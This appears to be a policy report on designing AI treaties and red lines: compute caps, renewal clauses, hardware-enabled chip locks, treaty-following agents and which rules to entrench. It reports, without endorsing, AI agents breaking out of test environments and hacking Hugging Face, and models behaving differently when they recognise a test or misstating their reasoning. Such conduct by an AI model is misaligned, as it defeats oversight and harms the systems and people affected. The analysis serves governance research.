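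Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the cap, so Finke would have a new organisation write the conditions later. The inspiration is the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research before they agreed on specific limits. AI moves much faster, so Finke would impose the cap immediately and postpone only the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept them, which should prevent conditions that are far too lax or too strict. If the parties hadn't accepted the conditions after five years, the agreement would end unless they extended it by two years.

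That last step is weak because, although Finke ranks accuracy first, the agreement ends on a date unrelated to the risk if the parties disagree. A state that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of parties could be enough to move to the next phase, but any such group would presumably include the United States and China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so its cap would stay in place if a review failed. This protects the cap better, but gives a state that wants to keep the cap little reason to agree on conditions for relaxing it.

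### Whether a known end date invites a race

Developers who expect an agreement to lapse can prepare for its end. Finke adds that companies could time their lobbying for the renewal decision. A known expiry date can make preparation worthwhile even if it doesn't make the agreement more likely to end.

Suppose it costs a company 10 a year to keep an unused data centre ready, and being ready on the day the cap ends is worth 50. If the cap has no end date but a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, the expected gain from a year of readiness is only 5, so the company doesn't keep the centre ready. The chance of collapse within five years is about 41 percent. Now suppose the cap has a five-year term and the same 41 percent chance of lapsing, but only on its last day. The company can wait until the final year, pay 10, and expect a gain of about 20. To discourage this, the chance of renewal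 would have to be at least 80 percent.

Preparing for a rule to expire can make its renewal less likely. A company with an idle data centre has a strong reason to lobby against an extension, and a rival state that sees the construction may start its own.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited new battleships until 31 December 1936. Britain ordered two battleships that July and began building both on 1 January 1937. Japan had started designing its enormous *Yamato* class well before the limits ended. The expiry date clearly affected when the building began, but it probably didn't cause the naval race. Japan had already given notice, and Britain was also rearming because of Germany.

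Preparation for the end of an AI agreement could be harder to see. Before New START expired, the United States and Russia had stored spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. Chips that run existing models under a training cap could similarly be switched to training soon after the cap ended, without new construction.

One remedy is to restrict preparation as well as training, for example by limiting how many chips anyone may gather at one site until the agreement expires. Finke notes that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. Another remedy is to decide on renewal early, as the parties to the North American trade agreement do. If the parties to a five-year cap voted after three years, a refusal to renew would leave them two years to negotiate, though companies would also have two years to prepare.

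The parties could also have the cap loosen gradually after a failed renewal. If it tripled each year instead of disappearing, being ready on the first day might be worth 15 to the company instead of 50. Its expected gain would fall to about 6, less than the 10 it would have to spend. The cap would still loosen without any evidence that larger models were safe, so a state that wanted to race would get part of what it wanted by refusing to renew. But the two governments would have a few years to change their minds while some limit remained.

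## Ways to make a commitment credible without a rigid text

Vetoes, withdrawal clauses and renewal dates affect a promise's credibility through the text of an agreement. But a rival mainly wants to know whether the other state will keep its word, which depends only partly on the text. If a state could make its promise credible in some other way, the parties could leave the text easy to improve.

### Costs that make a promise believable

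Patell and Guest think the United States could protect itself by credibly pledging not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, because a rival that expected such a threat might attack before the technology was ready. They take four kinds of *costly signal* from international relations research and add the *foreclosure guarantee*, which removes the option of breaking the promise.

| Method | What the state does | AI example |
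|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Arranges to lose something later if it breaks its promise | Publishes a rule that government AI must respect other countries' sovereignty, with a public process for changing it |
| Sunk cost | Pays now, whatever it does later | Funds research on making models follow that rule |
| Installment cost | Keeps paying later, whatever it does | Continues that research every year |
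| Reducible cost | Pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Houses its AI chips in a country that could seize them |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Makes breaking the promise impossible | Builds weapons that cannot carry out a first strike |

Sunk costs are a poor way to make this commitment credible. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 30. A government that did not want to dominate its rivals would pay up to 30 to avoid that war. A government that planned to dominate them, and valued domination at 100, would pay up to 130, because peace would also give it time to build the AI it needed. The aggressive government would match any payment the peaceful one was willing to make, so the payment would tell a rival nothing about which government it faced. Installment costs have the same flaw. The research in the table is an especially weak signal, because developers want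 models that follow their rules anyway.

Tying hands can change what a state does later, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain. For public promises, the penalty is mostly damage to the government's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and a government able to dominate its rivals might not need their goodwill. Congress could raise the penalty by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict partly as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week, so it might not cover an attack by AI systems that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour.

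A government can also back its promise with a deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise, whether or not anyone disapproves. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Chips are better for this than money because they could stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a government could wait until it got its money back and then attack. An aggressive government might still try to take the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the adversary at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin.

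A foreclosure guarantee would reassure any rival that believed it, but it is the hardest of the five to provide. Developers can't reliably make a model refuse every request of a certain kind. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. A model that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. Developers might try to make each generation pass the restriction on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could make a model's goals harder to correct, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in badly chosen principles.

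Narrower guarantees may be more practical. A missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace only has to detect its location, while one that fires only in self-defence has to determine who attacked first, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if the United States carries out a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, known as *snapback*. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China disputed the legality of this. Automatic punishment can do great harm if a false report triggers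 it. Giving somebody the power to stop it would reduce that risk, but a state strong enough to dominate others might also be able to get the punishment stopped.

### What a rival has to believe

Because of the power shift problem, a deposit that is large enough today could be far too small once AI has raised the gain from breaking the promise. The United States would then have to agree to a larger deposit just as it began to need other countries less. Patell and Guest suggest, very speculatively, depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

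The type shift problem concerns a change of leaders or aims, and Patell and Guest work out how much doubt about this a rival can tolerate. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival, V what it would lose if the United States later turned on it, and p the chance that a peaceful American government becomes aggressive by then. Waiting has an expected loss of pV, so the rival holds back only if:

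p ≤ c/V

If a rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, it attacks once it puts the chance of a change leading to its domination above 10 percent. Probably no government could convince the rival that the risk will stay below that level across several elections.

This calculation assumes the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 40 percent chance that AI can provide such an advantage and, if it can, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.4 × 0.5 × p × 100, or 20p, and the rival holds back as long as p is no more than 50 percent.

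Patell and Guest think major policy effort and technical breakthroughs might make a promise of restraint credible even if adversaries had no such doubts, though this would be difficult. They consider it more realistic that adversaries would be uncertain, in which case several modest measures together could be enough. For example, the United States might appoint officials with a record of restraint and hold regular talks that gave adversaries fresh evidence about its aims. But the uncertainty could shrink as AI improves, and measures that had worked for years might then stop working even if American policy hadn't changed.

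### Early detection

Patell and Guest mostly ask how a state could reassure others about an advantage it might soon have. A training cap is meant to stop either state from gaining such an advantage, so inspectors mainly need to catch a violation before it produces a large lead.

Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model how detection affects the temptation to cheat. They set the value of staying in the agreement at 1. The expected value of cheating is the value of winning the race times the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the cheater's chance of winning. If inspectors detect the violation quickly, the other state starts racing almost immediately and the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50 percent. The table assumes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and uses illustrative chances of winning.

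| Value of winning | Fast detection (55% chance of winning) | Slow detection (80% chance of winning) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.44 |

Cheating is worthwhile when the figure is above 1. Fast detection therefore makes both states better off complying, though the margin is small if they value winning twice as much as the existing balance of power.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. If inspectors can match all of it to permitted work, no large-scale computing is left for forbidden work. The paper suggests this would be less intrusive than tracking other resources, such as algorithms.

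Verification leaves the parties fairly free to revise the text. They could raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and keep the same inspectors and much of the same equipment. Replacing the cap with a different kind of rule would be harder, because inspectors can only enforce what they can measure. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that an ideal agreement might depend on a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe. They use training computation as a proxy because they think AI safety is too poorly understood for anything better. Once governments have spent billions on counting computation, they may be slow to give up that measure even if a better one appears.

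Governments would also have to build much of this system before they agreed on a cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such a regime could become infeasible if controls on AI hardware fail or training thresholds lose their effect. It recommends starting now to track chips and invest in ways to monitor them, which would not commit anyone to a halt.

### A shared ability to stop

Inspectors can report a violation but can't end it. Finke contrasts ordinary agreements, where a state that cheats mainly risks its reputation, with proposals in which the members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. If each state's chips needed a digital licence that the other regularly renewed, a state that detected a forbidden training run could stop it by refusing to renew the licence. It would no longer have to trust its rival's intentions or threaten to race. Finke hopes for such a system but assumes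 it won't exist.

If every state has to sign a chip licence, any one of them can halt the others' chips, whereas if one signature is enough, the chips stop only when all the states refuse to sign. Requiring only one signature protects a country from a hostile neighbour, but it wouldn't enforce a cap between the United States and China, because each would sign its own licences.

The first arrangement would enforce the cap, but each state would have to trust the other not to switch off the chips its banks and hospitals rely on during an unrelated dispute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more limited version, in which chips would need several states' approval only for certain steps, such as large new training runs. This version would be less dangerous but harder to build. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely use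 a veto over computing, and think it would mostly help a country that was behind bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. A country with a clear lead might refuse the arrangement for that reason.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal is to build the commitment into the AI systems that governments use. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) describe agents that follow a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant provisions, consider what they could mean and estimate the chance that its plan would break one. If that chance was above an agreed level, it would refuse, for example when an official ordered it to help with a forbidden training run. The design is also meant to prevent agents from breaking a treaty for their government's benefit without being ordered to,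 which would let the government deny responsibility.

The agent would make the first interpretation of the treaty. By default it would apply the rules of the Vienna Convention, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The rules also take account of the parties' later agreements and practice. When a provision had two defensible readings, governments would probably want their agents to act like a government's lawyer, who might choose the more convenient reading, rather than a neutral judge, who would choose the better one. The two sides' agents might then follow different rules.

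Someone could also try to corrupt the evidence of how states had applied the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies of a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day in 2025, probably to influence language models.

The alternative is a special tribunal where human judges would make final rulings that the agents would have to follow. The judges could settle hypothetical cases before an agent faced them, and revise their interpretations as circumstances changed. But if the tribunal moved too far from what the states had intended, the states might leave.

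Agents could learn of amendments through retraining, or by checking a database of the parties' agreements before they acted. With a database, agents could start following a new cap within minutes of its adoption. But the database would also be an obvious target for tampering. If one state could edit it alone, that state could rewrite the promise without the other's consent, so both should probably have to approve every entry.

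Maas and Olasunkanmi leave the rules on withdrawal open, saying only that each agent must be able to tell which version or provisions of the treaty apply to its state. One solution would be to record notices of withdrawal in the database, so that agents keep obeying the treaty until the notice period ends. This would make it harder for a departing government to start cheating early, but after the notice period its agents would help it race. Training agents to obey the treaty forever would prevent that, but it would take away the right to withdraw that the treaty gave.

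In either case, the other state would have to confirm that its rival's agents followed the treaty and that the rival had no other agents. An agent's account of its reasoning is poor evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which language models explained the correct legal method and gave plausible answers without using the method. States could instead test the agents on many cases, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test. States would also have to repeat the checks for each new model. Treaty-following agents therefore seem more useful as an addition to verification than as a replacement for it.

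### When the lock is harder to change than the treaty

Aarne and Petrie's most ambitious design puts the rules into the chips, which would block forbidden training runs. The chips would accept new rules only if every state in an approving group had signed the update. A government that changed its mind would have to defeat the chips' protection or manufacture unrestricted ones, because giving notice would not free the chips it had. Either would take time and might alert its rival.

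This is a very credible commitment, but changing it requires unanimity, as in the treaties that are hardest to amend. The state most willing to take risks could therefore block any stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie also consider a *ratchet*, under which rules could only become more permissive. A ratchet would protect users from abusive new restrictions, but it would work badly for a training cap, which has to keep falling as training methods improve.

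To keep every chip up to date, each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and chips without a valid update would lock. Any approving state could then threaten, four times a year, to shut down the whole industry by withholding its approval. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority extend the old rules. With three approvers, two could keep the chips running if the third objected, though the same two could also work together to threaten the third.

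If the United States and China were the only approvers, there would be no useful majority. If an extension needed both signatures, either state could disable the chips by refusing to sign. If it needed only one, either state could keep an outdated rule in force indefinitely. It might also agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one on some of its own chips. As with a renewal clause, the two governments would have to choose whether the rule lapses or continues by default, but here a lapse would automatically disable the chips.

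Locked chips could also fail on one side only, because a state that found a flaw could unlock its own chips and then veto the repair while its rival remained bound. Under an agreement based on verification, the rival could start racing as soon as it detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025. Verification also better suits a text that people expect to correct, because two governments that agree the rule is wrong can stop enforcing it the same day.

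If states did want locked chips, they could make the default less severe. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with expired rules could still allow a few basic uses, such as small computations and perhaps running models already approved as safe. Hospitals could then keep using their AI systems while the two governments argued about the cap, and neither government would gain as much by holding out. But Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into the first generations of such chips.

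## Which AI rules should be hard to change

Locking a rule into AI chips would make it very hard to change, and few AI rules deserve that much protection. The usual candidates are *red lines*, prohibitions on a use or behaviour of AI that apply without case-by-case weighing. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a nonprofit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). Its organisers give ten examples, from AI that launches nuclear weapons to chatbots that pretend to be human. Even if all ten are worth prohibiting, the prohibitions need not be equally hard to repeal.

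### Six tests for entrenching a rule

The earlier comparison of a rule that is easy to change with one that is hard to change depended heavily on its assumptions. Six tests can help show whether those assumptions favour entrenching a particular rule.

A rule that is hard to change should be unlikely to prove mistaken. One sign of this is that people struggle to describe evidence that would make them want to drop it. The rule should also be one that someone will be strongly tempted to break or weaken, because a rule everybody wants to keep needs little protection. For example, no party is likely to campaign to repeal the ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, which the EU added to its AI Act in 2026. Finally, the harm if the rule fails should be irreversible. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike, whereas a legislature that repeals a labelling rule can restore it after seeing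 the results.

The definition in a hard-to-change rule has to survive technical change, or the fixed text may forbid the wrong thing. Broad agreement matters because a narrow majority that entrenches its own views gives everyone else a reason to look for ways around them. Finally, the harm should be tolerable if the rule proves wrong. A rule with only a 5 percent chance of being mistaken could still be a bad one to entrench if the mistake would delay most medical research for a decade.

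The tests sometimes conflict. Entrenchment is useful when governments are tempted to break a rule, but the same temptation can make entrenchment fail. Governments also agree most easily on rules that none of them wants to break, where entrenchment is least useful. Counting how many tests a rule passes would therefore be misleading.

### Six rules compared

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a rule that is hard to change. It is hard to imagine test results that would make a government want software to start a nuclear war on its own. The strongest argument against the ban is that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to decide whether to retaliate, which is why two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated response system in 2019. That argument would be most tempting in a crisis, which is a reason to settle the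 rule beforehand. If the ban proved mistaken, retaliation might be slower or less certain, but a state could compensate in other ways, such as keeping missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike.

The definition is fairly clear for launch but less clear for advice. A president who receives an AI warning that missiles will land in six minutes may have no real chance to disagree with it. The campaign's example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which could include early warning, so the narrower ban on launch is better to entrench. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in 2024, and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia joined neither. Inspectors are unlikely to see inside a nuclear command system, so entrenchment would do little to reassure a rival that suspected cheating.

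The campaign's example of a rule on self-copying would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Copying and improvement need separate rules. Companies have little reason to want a model that copies itself onto computers it has no permission to use, though they may be tempted to skimp on precautions. A ban on such copying would do little harm even if it proved unnecessary, and an escaped copy could be impossible to recall.

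A ban on AI agents "capable" of copying themselves without authorisation could outlaw many useful agents. Copying a model mostly means moving files, so an agent that can run software and rent servers may need only access to its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A rule that bans unauthorised copying itself, with a duty to prevent it, would probably last longer. Regulators would still have to define authorisation, because cloud software routinely starts new copies of a model under a standing instruction.

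AI self-improvement is much harder to regulate. AI companies already use their models for research and are strongly tempted to go further, and there is no agreed measure of when an improvement becomes significant. An overly broad ban could also stop safety research. The threshold for needing permission should therefore be easy to revise, even if the duty to get permission is not.

A numerical compute threshold is a poor candidate for entrenchment because any figure will probably become wrong within a few years as training methods improve. But companies will be strongly tempted to exceed any cap, and some models trained above it could do irreversible harm, so negotiators could entrench the duty to have a limit and leave the number to a faster procedure. If governments could abolish the limit as easily as adjust it, companies could lobby for abolition every time the number came up for review.

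Incident reporting has the widest support of the six. Even the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Companies may want to hide embarrassing failures, but a legislature that let the duty lapse could restore it a year later and would have lost a year of reports. The definition of a serious incident will also need adjusting. A reporting office with twenty staff, each reviewing two reports a day, could read about 8,800 in a year of 220 working days. If a wide definition brought in 30,000, most would go unread, and narrowing the definition shouldn't require a treaty conference. Two rival states might want stronger protection for a narrower duty to warn each other within hours that a dangerous system has escaped, because a late warning could be useless.

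An inspectorate's powers need protection because a government that plans to exceed the cap will first want to stop inspectors from observing it. Restoring access later does not recover the observations they missed. After Iran removed monitoring cameras in 2022, the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making, and readmitting inspectors could not fill that gap. An AI inspectorate's access, budget and freedom to publish should therefore be harder to change than the limits it checks. Its methods should stay easy to change because a list of approved instruments could soon become outdated.

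The main obstacle is a lack of agreement. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty. These objections are partly about the harm a mistake could do. An inspector could steal a design, or a government could use inspections to harass a rival's companies.

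The last rule is a ban on superintelligence until stated conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. This ban would be more tempting to break than any of the other rules, and the harm if it failed could be permanent.

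The proposed ban on superintelligence does badly on most of the other tests. Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before building it, so a workable ban would have to forbid steps towards superintelligence, and experts disagree about which steps matter. The American government is firmly opposed. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). And if superintelligence turned out to be safe, a long ban could delay cures for diseases and much economic growth. The conditions for lifting the ban reduce that risk, but someone would have to decide when they had been met. If seven in ten experts thought a design was safe, the two sides could still disagree about whether the condition had been met.

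| Rule | Unlikely to be mistaken | Strong temptation | Irreversible harm | Lasting definition | Broad agreement | Tolerable cost if wrong | What to make hard to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI launch of nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | The ban on launch |
| No unauthorised self-copying | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | The ban on the act |
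| Compute threshold | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | The duty to have a limit |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes | Urgent warnings between states |
| Inspectorate's powers | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Access, budget and freedom to publish |
| No superintelligence until conditions are met | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed | The ban, with a workable way to lift it |

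Someone who expects inspectors to abuse their powers, or who thinks superintelligence is decades away, would fill in parts of this table differently. The case for entrenching the superintelligence ban rests almost entirely on how permanent the harm could be, so people who doubt that harm have little reason to support entrenching it.

### Where the campaigns stand

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In early December, governments had not reached such an agreement and were not close to one. The organisers had also described a more modest goal for the year, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial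 statement launching them.

Governments have moved towards that goal but have not reached it. On 21 September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada and Singapore but not the United States or China, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to let independent evaluators test models before release. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they named no thresholds.

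Three days later, the organisers of the red lines campaign and their allies welcomed the leaders' call in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and urged governments to start negotiating thresholds immediately. Their priority was to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. They objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. Brakel (2026) also wanted an immediate limit in *We must pressure AI companies*.

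In November, President Macron of France hosted talks that produced another declaration. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This is close to one of the campaign's examples, a ban on AI that people could not immediately switch off if they lost control of it. But that promise does not commit developers to abandon a model that learns to get around its off switch. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

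Even milder texts have divided governments. The United States and the EU both objected to a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, which a UN committee approved with 79 countries in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), António Guterres has now asked countries to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, which would be about eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

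Scientists have been more specific than governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and Western countries. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, these researchers proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers to show that they will not cross these lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

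A burden of proof may be easier to entrench than a technical test, because it can stay the same while the evidence improves. But someone must decide how much evidence is enough. A regulator that demanded a mathematical proof nobody could provide would ban the whole class of systems, while one that accepted a few weeks of testing might prevent very little.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to agree on red lines before a crisis and include them in draft treaties that could be adopted quickly afterwards. They think the obstacles to a binding agreement are now nearly insurmountable, but that a disaster could weaken vetoes and make inaction unacceptable. Without preparation, governments might respond with badly designed rules. One precedent they cite is the response to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986. Governments were able to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear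 accidents that September, partly because international guidelines on the subject already existed.

The nuclear precedent is more encouraging for incident reporting than for red lines. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it still left each country to regulate its own reactors. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was followed by meetings and declarations but no red lines, so a much larger shock may be necessary. A treaty prepared in advance might not suit the crisis that leads governments to adopt it. After a financial crash caused by AI trading systems, for example, they might adopt a treaty about escaped models because it was the only one ready. Any treaty they adopt in a hurry should therefore have an early review, even if its main prohibitions are hard to repeal.

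Some people would ban certain AI capabilities permanently. The organisers of the red lines campaign define a red line as covering things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", and their example about switching AI off includes no condition for lifting the ban. By contrast, Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* requests a pause, which could presumably end. An advantage of a permanent ban is that nobody can falsely claim to have met the conditions for lifting it. But its supporters have to be confident that no future evidence could change their minds, which is much easier for nuclear launch than for self-improvement.

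### Objections to red lines

The most common complaint is that the red lines are undefined. In an online discussion after the campaign's launch, one critic argued that a red line should have a clear trigger, and that the campaign's examples were generic targets for regulation. Another worry was that the signatories might have different rules in mind and quarrel once negotiations began. One organiser replied that naming a specific line would probably have made the campaign fail, and that even the core team was unsure about the wording, since some versions might do more harm than good.

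That was probably sensible for a petition, but it is a reason not to entrench any of the wordings yet. The organiser had a better argument about arbitrary thresholds. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants choose a tolerable chance of disaster even though nothing in nature fixes the number. AI regulators could do the same, with a technical body updating the tests. But engineers have decades of data on how aircraft fail, while estimates of the chance that an AI system will escape human control vary enormously.

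Others think red lines are premature. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, which is a reason for caution about limits on scale but has little bearing on nuclear launch. Governments have sometimes banned a weapon early, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them on the battlefield. Had they waited, armies could have bought the lasers and contractors could have come to depend on the orders. But blinding lasers had limited military value, so the ban is weak evidence of whether governments would give up something they badly wanted.

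Red lines could also favour companies that are already ahead. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused some large technology companies of stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Leading developers do ask for restrictions, as Euronews reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). If proving that a model is safe costs $50 million, a company with billions in revenue can pay, but a start-up probably can't. A ban on models whose safeguards users can remove would most affect developers who publish their weights. Signatories of the Paris declaration recognised both the risk from such models and the benefits of open development, but didn't say how to reconcile them.

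How much a rule favours incumbents depends on what they already have. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch gives no AI company an advantage, but a ban on training anything larger than today's best models would protect the companies that own those models and the countries where they are based. This is a reason to review the training ban often, or to require those companies to share access to their models. But an incumbent's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong, since a company that understands a danger may also profit from limiting it.

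### Fixed principles and adjustable annexes

A treaty can fix its principles and put the details in an annex that is easier to amend, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules. An AI treaty might permanently forbid AI models from copying themselves without authorisation, and define authorisation in an annex. This allows frequent corrections, but the people who control the annex can change what the principle means. If they decided that a company's standing instruction to "expand as needed" counted as authorisation, a model could copy itself to thousands of new servers without violating the treaty.

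An annex can also make a treaty much stricter. The whaling convention of 1946, which was meant partly to support the orderly development of the whaling industry, put catch limits in a schedule that three quarters of the members voting could change. In 1982 members amended the schedule to set commercial catch limits at zero, starting in 1986, and promised to reconsider by 1990. The limits are still zero, because raising them also takes three quarters of the votes. Norway hunts whales under a formal objection, and Japan left the convention in 2019.

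Many conservationists would call this a success, and some whale populations have recovered. But governments that joined the treaty to manage whaling ended up bound by a ban on it. Governments considering an AI treaty will notice that a technical annex could be used to ban their AI industry's work in the same way. They could limit how far the annex may go without a full amendment, but AI progress could soon push the right compute cap outside the permitted range, as in the earlier example.

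### Making tightening easier than loosening

*Asymmetric amendment* makes a rule easier to tighten than to loosen, as the EU's AI Act does to some extent for its list of high-risk uses. In a treaty between the United States and China, a lower compute cap could take effect unless either country objected within fourteen days, while a higher cap would need both signatures and published test results. This suits a compute cap because a fixed cap becomes looser in effect as training methods improve. It also suits rules that could be fatal if too loose but only expensive if too strict.

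The drawback of asymmetric rules is that mistaken restrictions accumulate. Suppose a technical body adds two restrictions a year and one in four is a mistake, so it makes one mistake every two years on average. If legislators remove half of the outstanding mistakes each year, about one will remain after ten years. If asymmetric rules let them remove only a tenth each year, more than three will remain. People may then lose respect for the sound restrictions too.

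Negotiators will also anticipate the asymmetry. A government that wants a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but expects a later tenfold cut that it won't be able to reverse may insist on starting at 10²⁵. A state that is behind in AI could propose cuts mainly to slow the leader. The leader could object under the two-state procedure, but not if a majority of members could impose a cut.

It isn't always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. Suppose a council replaces the compute cap with a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Large but harmless models would become legal, while some small and dangerous ones would become illegal. Whoever decides whether this counts as tightening also decides which majority it needs. A treaty could treat every mixed change as loosening, but that would make it hard to replace a poor measure of risk with a better one.

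Making new restrictions temporary would reduce some of these problems. A restriction could take effect at once and lapse after a year unless the parties confirmed it by the same majority required to loosen the rule. Mistaken restrictions would then lapse by default, but a determined minority could also make sound ones lapse by refusing to confirm them.

### Entrenching the procedure

Negotiators could instead leave the substance of a rule easy to change and entrench the procedure for changing it. A treaty might let the council set any compute cap it liked, but only after independent evaluators published their tests, outsiders had sixty days to respond and the council explained its decision. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator, whose limit follows the evidence. Negotiators who disagree about the right cap may still agree on how to choose one.

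A procedure can stay in place but no longer serve its purpose. The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments, without changing the rules on appeals. A government could similarly appoint evaluators who always found that larger models were safe. The council would follow every step, publishing their reports and waiting sixty days, and then raise the cap.

Sixty days may also be too long to wait. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is more than half a doubling. An emergency exception would help, but governments could start using it for ordinary changes.

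An entrenched procedure also reassures a rival less than an entrenched limit does. A rival that has stopped its own training wants to know what the other state will be doing in five years, and the procedure establishes only how that will be decided. An entrenched procedure may be enough for reporting forms or the compute threshold. For nuclear launch, the rival would presumably want the ban itself to be hard to repeal.

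### Keeping options open

People often argue that humanity should keep its options open while it is still learning about AI. This argument counts against making contested values hard to change. The American constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently prevented later amendments from abolishing slavery, though too few states ratified it. Many who voted for these terms thought they were settling a dangerous dispute.

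An AI rule could freeze values more effectively than other rules, because AI systems could help enforce it. For example, a treaty might require every model to refuse certain religious or political arguments. If most people learned about the world through such models, they might never hear the arguments that would persuade them to change the treaty. Rules like this should stay easy to repeal, even if nearly everyone supports them now.

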